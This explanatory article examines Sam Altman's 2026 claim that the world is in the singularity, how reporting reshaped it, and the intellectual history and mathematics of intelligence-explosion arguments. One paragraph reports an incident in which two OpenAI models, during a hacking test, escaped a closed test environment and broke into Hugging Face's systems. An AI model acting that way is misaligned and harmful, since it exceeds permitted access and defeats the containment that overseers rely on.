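# Sam Altman's claim that the world is already in the singularity

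## What Altman said, and where the September 2026 wording comes from

In September 2026, news reports credited Sam Altman with saying that the world is already roughly in the "AI singularity" and that AI will exceed human intelligence in all domains by 2030. Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. "Singularity" is a disputed term for the point or period at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Some writers use it to mean machines that improve themselves, others a future that people can no longer foresee, and others technical change that compounds. Altman has used it to mean a gradual process with no single turning point.

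Both statements are based on things Altman said, but he said them at different times, and neither in September 2026. The first comes from a July 2026 podcast, and the second is a reporter's paraphrase of a forecast he made in September 2025.

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It is also a business, and it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *‘Ill-advised moment’: OpenAI’s Altman rules out 2026 IPO amid AI safety fears* (2026). Altman therefore has a commercial interest in how investors and governments see the present state of AI. His position lets him see systems that outsiders have not tried, but it is also a reason to ask for evidence beyond his word.

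### Some basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on adjustable values, often many billions of them. During training, a computer sets these values automatically by repeatedly running the model on examples or tasks, scoring the output, and shifting the values slightly in the direction that would have scored better. The language models behind ChatGPT first learn in this way to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train them further on work that people or software can grade, such as programs that must run or answers that human raters compare.

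An AI agent is a model that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can read files, write a program, run it, look at the error message and try again, for hours if necessary, without anyone approving each step.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, but definitions vary and Altman accepts a different one. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), the magazine's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, suggested to him that AI reaches AGI when it outperforms people at most economically viable work. He agreed, but added that many people define the term very differently and called arguing over whether AI has reached AGI a distraction. A system might meet this definition and not the usual one if it did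 most paid work better than people but still failed at some intellectual tasks that any adult can do. Shontell also pointed out that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already applied the term to Astra, OpenAI's newest public model.

Superintelligence is the stronger notion, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at practically every intellectual task. The Washington Times (2025) described it as theoretical AI that far surpasses human abilities "across all cognitive domains", which is close to the second half of the September claim. Predicting that AI will exceed human intelligence in all domains by 2030 is in effect predicting superintelligence by then. Altman has at times used a looser definition. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said that AI capable of making scientific discoveries that unaided humans can't would start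 to feel like something people could properly call superintelligence.

Recursive self-improvement means AI builds its own successors, each of which is better at building the next. In a reply to Altman, the University of Sydney says a singularity has two defining features, which are this repetition and machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence. A researcher who asks a model to write part of the code for the next model is using AI to speed up AI development, but the process is not fully recursive as long as people choose the experiments, judge the results and decide what to build. Much of the argument about Altman's remark is over how much of this work AI has taken over.

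### The remark of 25 July 2026

The statement about the present comes from *Relentless*, a podcast on which Ti Morse mostly interviews founders of technology companies. The episode, *Sam Altman - How to Start a Startup* (Morse, 2026), came out on 25 July 2026 and runs just under an hour and ten minutes. *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026), an article on the Turkish site Teknoblog, puts the start of the passage at about 16 minutes and 46 seconds.

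Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and then, "This is the moment." This wording comes from Quiroz-Gutierrez's Fortune report, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Other outlets print the first sentence with trivial differences, such as "we're" for "we are".

The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* contains the longest quotation and the only account of what prompted it. Altman was asked what drives the heads of big technology companies and how the way they work differs from ten years ago. He answered that his main motivation is that he cannot imagine doing anything more interesting or important, and went straight on to the singularity. He said that ten years earlier it had been a far-off dream at best, which he and his colleagues talked about over lunch without being serious. He said he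 had waited for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world.

Altman's sentence is part of an answer about motivation. In the quoted passage, he doesn't define "singularity" or give any measurement to support the claim. The Indian Express paraphrases him as saying in the same conversation that AI has been advancing exponentially (multiplying by a similar factor in each period) and that no single moment stands out as the tipping point. That remark is the nearest thing to an explanation, and it fits a gradual process better than a threshold that the world crossed on some date in July.

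Most news reports mentioned the remark alongside an incident that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. During a test of their hacking ability, two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Morse's listing gives the release date but not the recording date, so it is unclear whether Altman had the incident in mind.

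### How "like" became "roughly"

The September wording passed through at least two news outlets. Business Insider ran a report headlined *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity*, which opened with the thought that the AI race had reached a point from science fiction novels. An article of 22 September 2026 on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg credits Business Insider, opens with the same thought, and translates the quotation as "Сега сме, сякаш, в сингулярност". The word "сякаш", used where Altman said "like", means "as if" or "seemingly", and "roughly" is a fair translation back into English.

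Other translators had rendered the word differently in July. Jucan (2026), in *Șeful OpenAI spune că am ajuns în „singularitatea”*, used the Romanian "practic" ("practically"). A second Romanian version, Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, has "ca să spun așa" ("so to speak"). The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026), chose "差不多" ("more or less"). Some outlets dropped the word, including The Indian Express in its quotation and ABC News in the title of a video, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (ABC News, 2026).

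Altman's "like" is more likely filler than a hedge. In spoken English the word can mark an approximation, but it can also be filler, and Altman uses it often. In the same answer he called the singularity of ten years ago "like a far off dream", where the word adds nothing. He also didn't hedge in what follows the disputed sentence, where he said that this is the moment and that "now we're actually in the moment" of the old lunch conversations. A reader of the September version would think Altman more cautious than he was, since "roughly in the singularity" sounds like a considered estimate that the world has got most of the way.

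The Bulgarian summary changed the claim further. It replaced Altman's "we" with "the world" and defined the singularity as a period in which capabilities build up quickly and AI systems begin to help develop the technology itself, a definition Altman did not give in the quoted passage. After a semicolon, it added in the present tense that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all domains by 2030, although Vesti.bg dates that forecast to the previous year in the body of the article. Someone who read only the summary would see a single, current statement in two parts, and the claim circulated in that form.

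### Where the 2030 half comes from

Versions of the July story in several languages agree that the forecast was a year old, but they differ on how much it covered. IT之家 and Știrile ProTV say it covered every domain. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* describes AI exceeding human intelligence "across the board", while the Indian newspaper Mint says "across most fields", which is much weaker. None of them quotes Altman for it.

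They do pair it with a second prediction, that AI could come to perform 30% to 40% of the tasks people now do. The likely source is an interview Altman gave to the German newspaper *Die Welt* in September 2025, which contained both a 2030 forecast and the 30% to 40% figure. Fortune reported him as saying he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no models able to "do things that we ourselves cannot do". The phrase about surpassing human intelligence comes from Fortune's headline. A model that does some things no person can do would be much easier to build than one that beats people at everything.

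Fortune also republished its story about the forecast before the podcast came out. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) ran on 21 June 2026 with the same present-tense headline as the original. The text places the interview in late 2025, and a line at the foot gives the date of the original, but a reader who saw only the headline in search results would have taken it for news.

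### What Altman said in September

In no known statement from September 2026 does Altman repeat that the world is in the singularity. He spoke in public often that month, mostly about danger. On Friday 11 September, seven weeks after the podcast, he told Fortune's Alyson Shontell that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade would be an unacceptable risk (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*). Three days later he wrote on X that people could "lose control of the future to AI"; Insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reproduced the post.

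In the passages that reporters picked out, Altman came closest to the July remark when he told Shontell that the world is "at a point on the curve with great potential and real risk". Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* also quotes him as saying "We are entering a new era". Both phrases are compatible with what he said in July, but the September articles that carried the singularity quotation repeated his optimism from July in a month when he was talking about slowing down.

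### What reporters added

Translation explains only part of the difference between what Altman said and the claim attributed to him. Reporters had to explain what a singularity is, and several presented their explanation as part of his claim. The clearest case is ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Its first sentence attributes to Altman the claim that AI has "reached a long-sought threshold in which the technology can improve itself", but nothing ABC News quotes from him goes that far.

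Business Insider defined the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, and reported that Altman believes this moment has arrived. The Indian Express reported that he had said an era of superintelligence has begun. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined the term as progress that accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it. It warned readers not to take the remark as confirmation that OpenAI had built AGI or a system that can improve itself without end.

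These claims would need different evidence. The ABC News version would need evidence that AI systems are producing better AI systems largely without people. The Business Insider version would need a comparison of abilities, and the Khaleej Times version would need some sign that experts can no longer make reliable predictions. Altman's quoted words don't commit him to any particular one of these. Showing that no AI yet improves itself unaided would refute the ABC News version, but it would refute Altman only if he meant that. The vagueness also makes his remark weaker as testimony, because he named nothing that an outsider could check.

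### A description and a forecast

The September claim combines a statement about the present with a prediction about the state of the world in 2030. The two contradict each other on the most common definition of the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. If the world is already in the singularity in that sense, there is nothing left to forecast for 2030. The statements are consistent only if the singularity is a period that has begun but not ended. Vesti.bg reaches much the same reading later in its article, where it attributes to Altman the broadest available meaning, a period of compounding progress.

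The forecast is the easier of the two to test. Because it covers "all domains", it would fail if people still led in even one field of intellectual work at the deadline. It is unclear whether manual work counts. The deadline is also ambiguous by up to a year, since Altman said "by the end of this decade, by 2030". Evidence from 2026 can make the forecast more or less likely but cannot settle it.

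Evidence from 2026 can bear directly on Altman's description of the present. It might include how much AI research is now done by AI, whether that has sped up progress, and how far the effects have spread beyond the laboratories. Which evidence counts, and how much would be enough, depends on the meaning of "singularity", a word in use for decades before Altman applied it to July 2026.

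## What "singularity" meant before Altman used it

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having an ordinary value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Physicists use the word for places such as the centre of a black hole, where their equations for gravity no longer work. Writers on technology borrowed it for a break in human history, and over about fifty years they proposed several different causes for it.

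### From von Neumann to Vinge

The first use of "singularity" that later writers cite is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who also worked on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that both seemed to be heading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

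This is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation he does not date, and it does not mention intelligent machines. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in the theory of complex numbers. Near such a point a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so nearby values do not show where it is heading. Both men would have known the term, but Ulam does not say how strictly he meant the comparison.

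The self-improvement sense of "singularity" is the mechanism that the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

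Good expected machines to pass quickly through the human level. He thought a machine with ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, since people can produce human brains by having children. But he thought that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also considered a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

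He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was more accurate about the method. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement and have high linguistic ability, which is a fair outline of the systems companies were selling sixty years later. Until such a machine existed, he wrote, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and computers in very close partnership. Good's account places this partnership before the intelligence explosion, so a researcher who spends the day directing AI agents would still be in the earlier stage.

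Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to this idea. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge's own list of his writings, dates his first use of it in print to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. To tie the forecast to specific dates, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast credited to Altman also uses the year 2030.

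Vinge used "singularity" in the unpredictability sense, for a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four routes to it: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to differ from people as much as people differ from other animals, which is why science fiction writers who tried to think past them met "an opaque wall across the future".

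Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, and thought that without superhuman minds the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also distinguished the singularity's approach from its arrival. Signs of the approach would include automation of higher and higher-level jobs and a faster spread of radical ideas, which in his experience had already dropped from decades to about eighteen months. The arrival would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who caused it. On Vinge's account, automated office work would be a sign that the singularity was approaching, but not proof that it had begun.

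### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, brought the word to a much larger public and changed its emphasis. His singularity is a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributed this change to what he called the law of accelerating returns, by which technology, like biological evolution, builds on its own results and so grows exponentially. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the early 2000s. The gradual process that Altman later described is closest to this accelerating-change sense of the word.

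Kurzweil credited both parts of his idea to von Neumann and quoted Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words. This turned an account of a conversation into a direct quotation, much as translation turned Altman's "like" into "roughly".

Kurzweil gave two main dates, 2029 and 2045. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, he expected both the hardware and the software of human-level AI by 2029 and bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. To pass, a computer must hold a written conversation that judges cannot tell from a person's. On the website of *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the singularity at 2045, when he expected the hardware produced to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts objected that it is unclear why this multiple should matter, or why the events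 he predicted for the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation.

Kurzweil took a partial answer from Good's line of thought. On the website he explained that machine intelligence will have access to its own design and will improve it in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people cannot follow. His singularity therefore combines general acceleration with self-improvement and some unpredictability. In 2005, 21 years before Altman's remark of July 2026, Kurzweil had already written, "We are now in the early stages of this transition."

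### Three separate claims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had written about the singularity since the 1990s, complained that people were mixing these ideas together. In a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he sorted them into three schools, which correspond to the accelerating-change, unpredictability and self-improvement senses. He gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

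The core claim about accelerating change is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong version adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim about unpredictability is that minds smarter than people will make the future different in kind, and the strong version is that nobody less intelligent can predict anything about it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. The core claim about self-improvement is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

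The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. People who extend today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, are making a forecast that would be impossible if the strong unpredictability claim were true. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong self-improvement claim. The Deep Blue example is also weaker than it looks, because a spectator who cannot guess the machine's next move can still safely bet that it will beat an amateur.

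Any one of the three could be true while the other two were false. Accelerating change would occur alone if human engineers kept doubling the output of energy, medicine and computing for a century, along curves anyone could extrapolate, and no machine ever outthought them. Self-improvement would occur alone if, after decades of technological stagnation, a laboratory built a system that redesigned itself several times in a month and then hit a physical limit. Its makers would need to have fixed its goals and be able to foresee what it would do with its new abilities. Unpredictability would occur alone if surgeons enhanced a brain to produce one superhuman mind that gained great influence and made decisions nobody could anticipate. That mind would have to be unable to make a better one, and technology elsewhere would have to be slowing down.

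Evidence for a singularity in one sense is therefore not necessarily evidence for one in another. Rapid growth in AI revenue or computing power is relevant to accelerating change, but it could come entirely from investors' money and human engineering. Experts' failure to predict the next year's discoveries is relevant to unpredictability, but experts also fail to predict wars and stock prices.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

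The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning in steps that opponents could dispute one at a time. He noted that people use "singularity" loosely for ever faster change with unpredictable consequences, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He took the core meaning to be Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

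Chalmers distinguished three levels. "AI" in his usage is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
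4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it. He let "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, which is far more cautious than Vinge or Kurzweil. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades (before about 2040). The executives who called OpenAI's Astra AGI in 2026 were in effect claiming that human-level AI had arrived sixteen years after his prediction.

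Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be an AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might lack consciousness or real understanding. Chalmers set this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that behave superintelligently would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

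The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, better versions will soon follow. Chalmers thought machine learning, the method behind today's language models, was probably of this kind, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Copying a brain is different, since a more exact copy is no cleverer. Chalmers saw little reason to accept another possible objection, that human intelligence is at or near a maximum.

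The third premise is the intelligence explosion. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If greater intelligence makes a system correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems, the first AI+ can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same amount, and so can each later generation. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and considered it the most promising place to attack.

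It could fail in three ways. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation makes possible only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations followed. With a steady 10% gain each time, it would multiply a hundredfold in 49 generations. Machines build better machines in both cases, so the fact that an AI has helped to build a better AI is consistent with either.

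Chalmers offered a narrower version of the thesis that is easier to defend. Proportionality has to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough generations (he suggested a hundred) to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that same ability, and a link from that ability to others people care about. The link may be strong for scientific skill and weak for wisdom. A machine could then start the process before it matched people overall. Chalmers accepted this possibility in principle, although he knew of no clear example.

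This possibility affects the September 2026 claim. AI that exceeds human intelligence in all domains is roughly what Chalmers calls AI+, which comes before the intelligence explosion in his main argument. If "singularity" means self-improvement, then Altman's remark and the 2030 forecast can both be true only if machines that are worse than people at many things have already begun to improve themselves.

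### The mathematics of an explosion

A simple equation shows when self-improvement explodes and when it runs down. Let A be a system's capability, expressed as a number, and suppose that it changes at the rate

dA/dt = c·A^(1+e)

Here c sets the speed, and e describes how progress so far affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, c·A^e, which is the proportion by which capability grows per year. If e is zero, this rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the rate rises as capability rises, and if e is negative, it falls.

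Separating the variables and integrating gives, for any e other than zero,

A(t) = [A0^(−e) − e·c·t]^(−1/e)

where A0 is the starting level. With e above zero, the expression in brackets shrinks steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·c·A0^e). At that moment A becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it is the only one of the three cases with a singularity in the strict sense. With e at zero, A gets as large as you like but is finite at every date. With e below zero, A still grows without limit, but it eventually falls behind any exponential, however slow.

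The table uses A0 = 1 and c = 0.693 a year, so capability doubles every year when e is zero. It shows A for three values of e.

| Years from the start | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | about 20 | about 1,000 | infinite after about 2.9 years |

The difference comes from the doubling times. With e = 0.5, the first doubling takes about ten months and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2.9 years. With e = −0.5, the first doubling takes fourteen months and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before.

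In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case with stronger feedback, which Chalmers called a speed explosion. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that human-level AIs then take over designing them. After two years the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed within four years. This is the growth equation with e = 1. Chalmers pointed out that these AIs get faster but not smarter. Vinge made a similar distinction when he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

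Finite energy and the laws of physics would stop the process before anything physical became infinite. An infinite value in the equation only means that growth becomes extremely steep until something the equation leaves out limits it. Chalmers thought the limits probably lie far above human ability, which would leave room for something that deserved to be called a singularity.

The value of e also depends on how people measure capability. If a score doubles every year, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year, so one researcher could report exponential growth and another linear growth for the same machines. Chalmers conceded that any intelligence measure on which his argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. The argument is interesting only for measures that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

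### Why an exponential has no beginning

As evidence that the transition had started, Kurzweil said that several trends were reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But an exponential curve has no knee. Something that doubles every year is always twice what it was a year earlier and half what it will be a year later. Moving along the curve has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis.

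The apparent bend depends on where the chart ends. On a chart of ten yearly doublings, the line seems flat until about year seven, when it reaches an eighth of its final height, and then it rises steeply. If you extend the chart to twenty years, the bend moves to about year seventeen, and the height at year ten is only about a tenth of one per cent of the new final height. People in any year can end the chart in their own year and conclude that they are living at the turning point.

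This is why "AI is improving exponentially", even when true, cannot by itself show that a singularity has begun. The statement would be just as true ten years earlier or later. Dating the start of a singularity requires something more, and there are two obvious candidates.

One is a threshold set by something outside the curve. Kurzweil told a parable about a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and comes back after seven more doublings to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Those weeks are special because of the size of the lake, since the growth rate never changed. A comparable threshold for AI might be when it can do all the work of an AI researcher. The parable also implies, though Kurzweil did not say so, that the lily pads cannot double an eighth time.

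The other candidate is a doubling time that keeps getting shorter, as it does when e is above zero. This is hard to establish from a short record. After one year the three cases in the table stand at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.3, and most measures of AI capability are too rough to tell these apart. Doubling times can also shorten because companies spend more money and hire more people. In the equation that is an increase in c, which ends when the money runs out. To show an explosion, researchers would have to separate AI's own contribution from the effect of spending, and they only began seriously trying to measure that contribution in 2025.

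### Thorstad's objection and the best reply

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepted for the sake of argument that machines have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He denied that anyone had given good reason to expect the growth in intelligence that the hypothesis says must follow. He was criticizing an ambitious form of the self-improvement sense, in which AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considered weaker claims about AI and economic growth to be separate and worth taking seriously.

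Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow to produce a singularity. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. Most defenders of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures fit the growth equation with e at about 0.8.

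Fast growth has often stopped. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that population would become infinite by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model described past growth well enough, but the feedback behind that growth did not last. Thorstad concluded that a claim of sustained hyperbolic growth starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

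He then gave reasons to expect e to be low. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but they needed far more people and money to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

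Riley Harris, who summarised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic, lists further reasons. AI research needs computation, data storage and other inputs, and the slowest of them can hold up the rest. Energy and money are limited. Exponential increases in computing power have also brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This last point is weak, at least for chess, because the usual chess rating is a logarithmic scale, on which a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. The choice of measure, which Chalmers worried about, can therefore make progress look slow as easily as fast.

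Thorstad also found the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. A modest difference in design ability led to a huge difference in what they could design. Thorstad replied that this shows at most that proportionality held at one point, while an explosion needs it to keep holding as intelligence increases. He added that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not design the computer. Bostrom's model assumed that a roughly constant design effort had doubled computing capacity every eighteen months, but the effort had grown enormously.

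The best reply came from a commenter on Harris's summary, who pointed to work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023). They showed that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas become much harder to find. For this to happen, AI must be able to do most economically useful work, and people must be able to turn economic output into more AI workers.

A simplified version of the idea fits the growth equation. Suppose that, with a fixed number of researchers, the growing difficulty of research would give e = −0.5. Capability would then reach about 20 after ten years, as in the table. Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and that the effective size of this workforce grows in proportion to A because each improvement produces better researchers or makes more of them affordable. This adds 1 to the exponent, so e becomes 0.5 and capability would explode in 2.9 years despite the same diminishing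 returns. If the workforce grew only with the square root of A, the two effects would cancel and growth would be exponential.

This weakens Thorstad's historical evidence considerably. The drug and chip figures come from industries with human researchers, whose number does not rise automatically when a drug works or a chip gets faster. The figures measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is one of the two factors that determine the sign of e. The other is how much the research workforce grows when its own product improves, and there is little evidence about that from before AI.

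Someone defending the paper in the same discussion replied that it treated diminishing returns as one of five reasons to ask for a strong argument, not as a decisive one. They added that economic models do not settle a question about machine intelligence, and that an economy growing by a steady 10% a year is growing fast without accelerating. Both points are fair. An economy full of AI workers could grow very quickly while the workers stayed at about the human level. That would be accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense but would fall well short of Chalmers's AI++.

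Bottlenecks are the harder problem for the reply. If research also needs experiments on scarce chips, doubling the number of AI researchers will not double the amount of research, and e may stay below zero however many researchers there are. Another commenter answered that researchers can often substitute one input for another, such as by inventing methods that need less data or using computing power to generate more data. How far they can do this is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between software, where an experiment may take an hour, and chip factories, which take years to build.

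One commenter asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. Measuring e with spending and human effort held constant would be a start. But his distinction between one point and the whole range would still apply, because a value above zero in 2026 would describe only one stretch of the curve, and the easy discoveries in AI research may run out as they did in drug research. Yudkowsky, who had long defended the strong self-improvement claim, framed the issue in much the same way. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) recast Good's idea as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself, and listed it as an open problem.

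## 2015 to early 2026: Altman's gradual singularity and dated forecasts

Altman wrote about machines more intelligent than people before OpenAI existed, at first as a danger. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, he said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In part 2 he suggested safeguards for whoever might build such a machine, including requiring human intervention before each round of improvement in self-improving software.

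Altman published part 2 alongside *Technology predictions*, a list of famous mistakes about technology. It includes the physicist Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as moonshine. The last entry is the view that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous on its face, which Altman credited to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. The entry just above it is the opposite kind of mistake, a confident 2013 forecast that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014.

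### From the singularity to "the merge"

By the end of 2017, Altman was talking about a gradual process. In *The Merge*, he discussed a popular question in Silicon Valley: when humans and machines would merge. Most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He wrote that people used to call the merge the singularity, and he offered two reasons why they had stopped. The prospect had become real enough to make them uncomfortable, and the word implies a single moment, whereas the merge now looked gradual, and gradual processes are hard to notice.

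He believed the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones already controlled what people did and when, social media feeds determined how they felt, and search engines determined what they thought. He described a feedback loop in which software changes people and people improve the software. In his account, people also build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips. He said the merge could eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

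Hudson (2017) replied within days that this was not the singularity in its traditional sense, in which machines improve so fast that predicting the future becomes pointless. Altman's merge was about human intelligence speeding up, which assumes the machines will want to take people with them. Hudson was also fairly sure the merge had not begun. Altman's examples support Hudson on this. A feed that affects its users' moods shows that they depend on software, but they could depend on it just as heavily if it never became more intelligent.

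Altman expected the merge sooner than most people did because computer hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially. "Double exponential functions get away from you fast," he wrote. But multiplying two exponentials gives only a faster exponential. If hardware and staff each double every two years, their product doubles every year. In a true double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as in the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. The loop in which AI designs better chips might produce growth like that.

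Altman was still afraid, as he had been in 2015. He thought a merge was probably the best case, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. In the alternative he described, people would serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

### A few thousand days and six words

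In September 2024 Altman published the essay *The Intelligence Age*. Lockwood's notes on it, also titled *The Intelligence Age*, quote its best-known forecast, that people may have superintelligence "in a few thousand days (!)". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, three thousand is December 2032 and four thousand is September 2035, so most readings of "a few" point to the early or middle 2030s. Altman said only that it was possible. He based his confidence on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which had improved predictably as developers put more resources into it.

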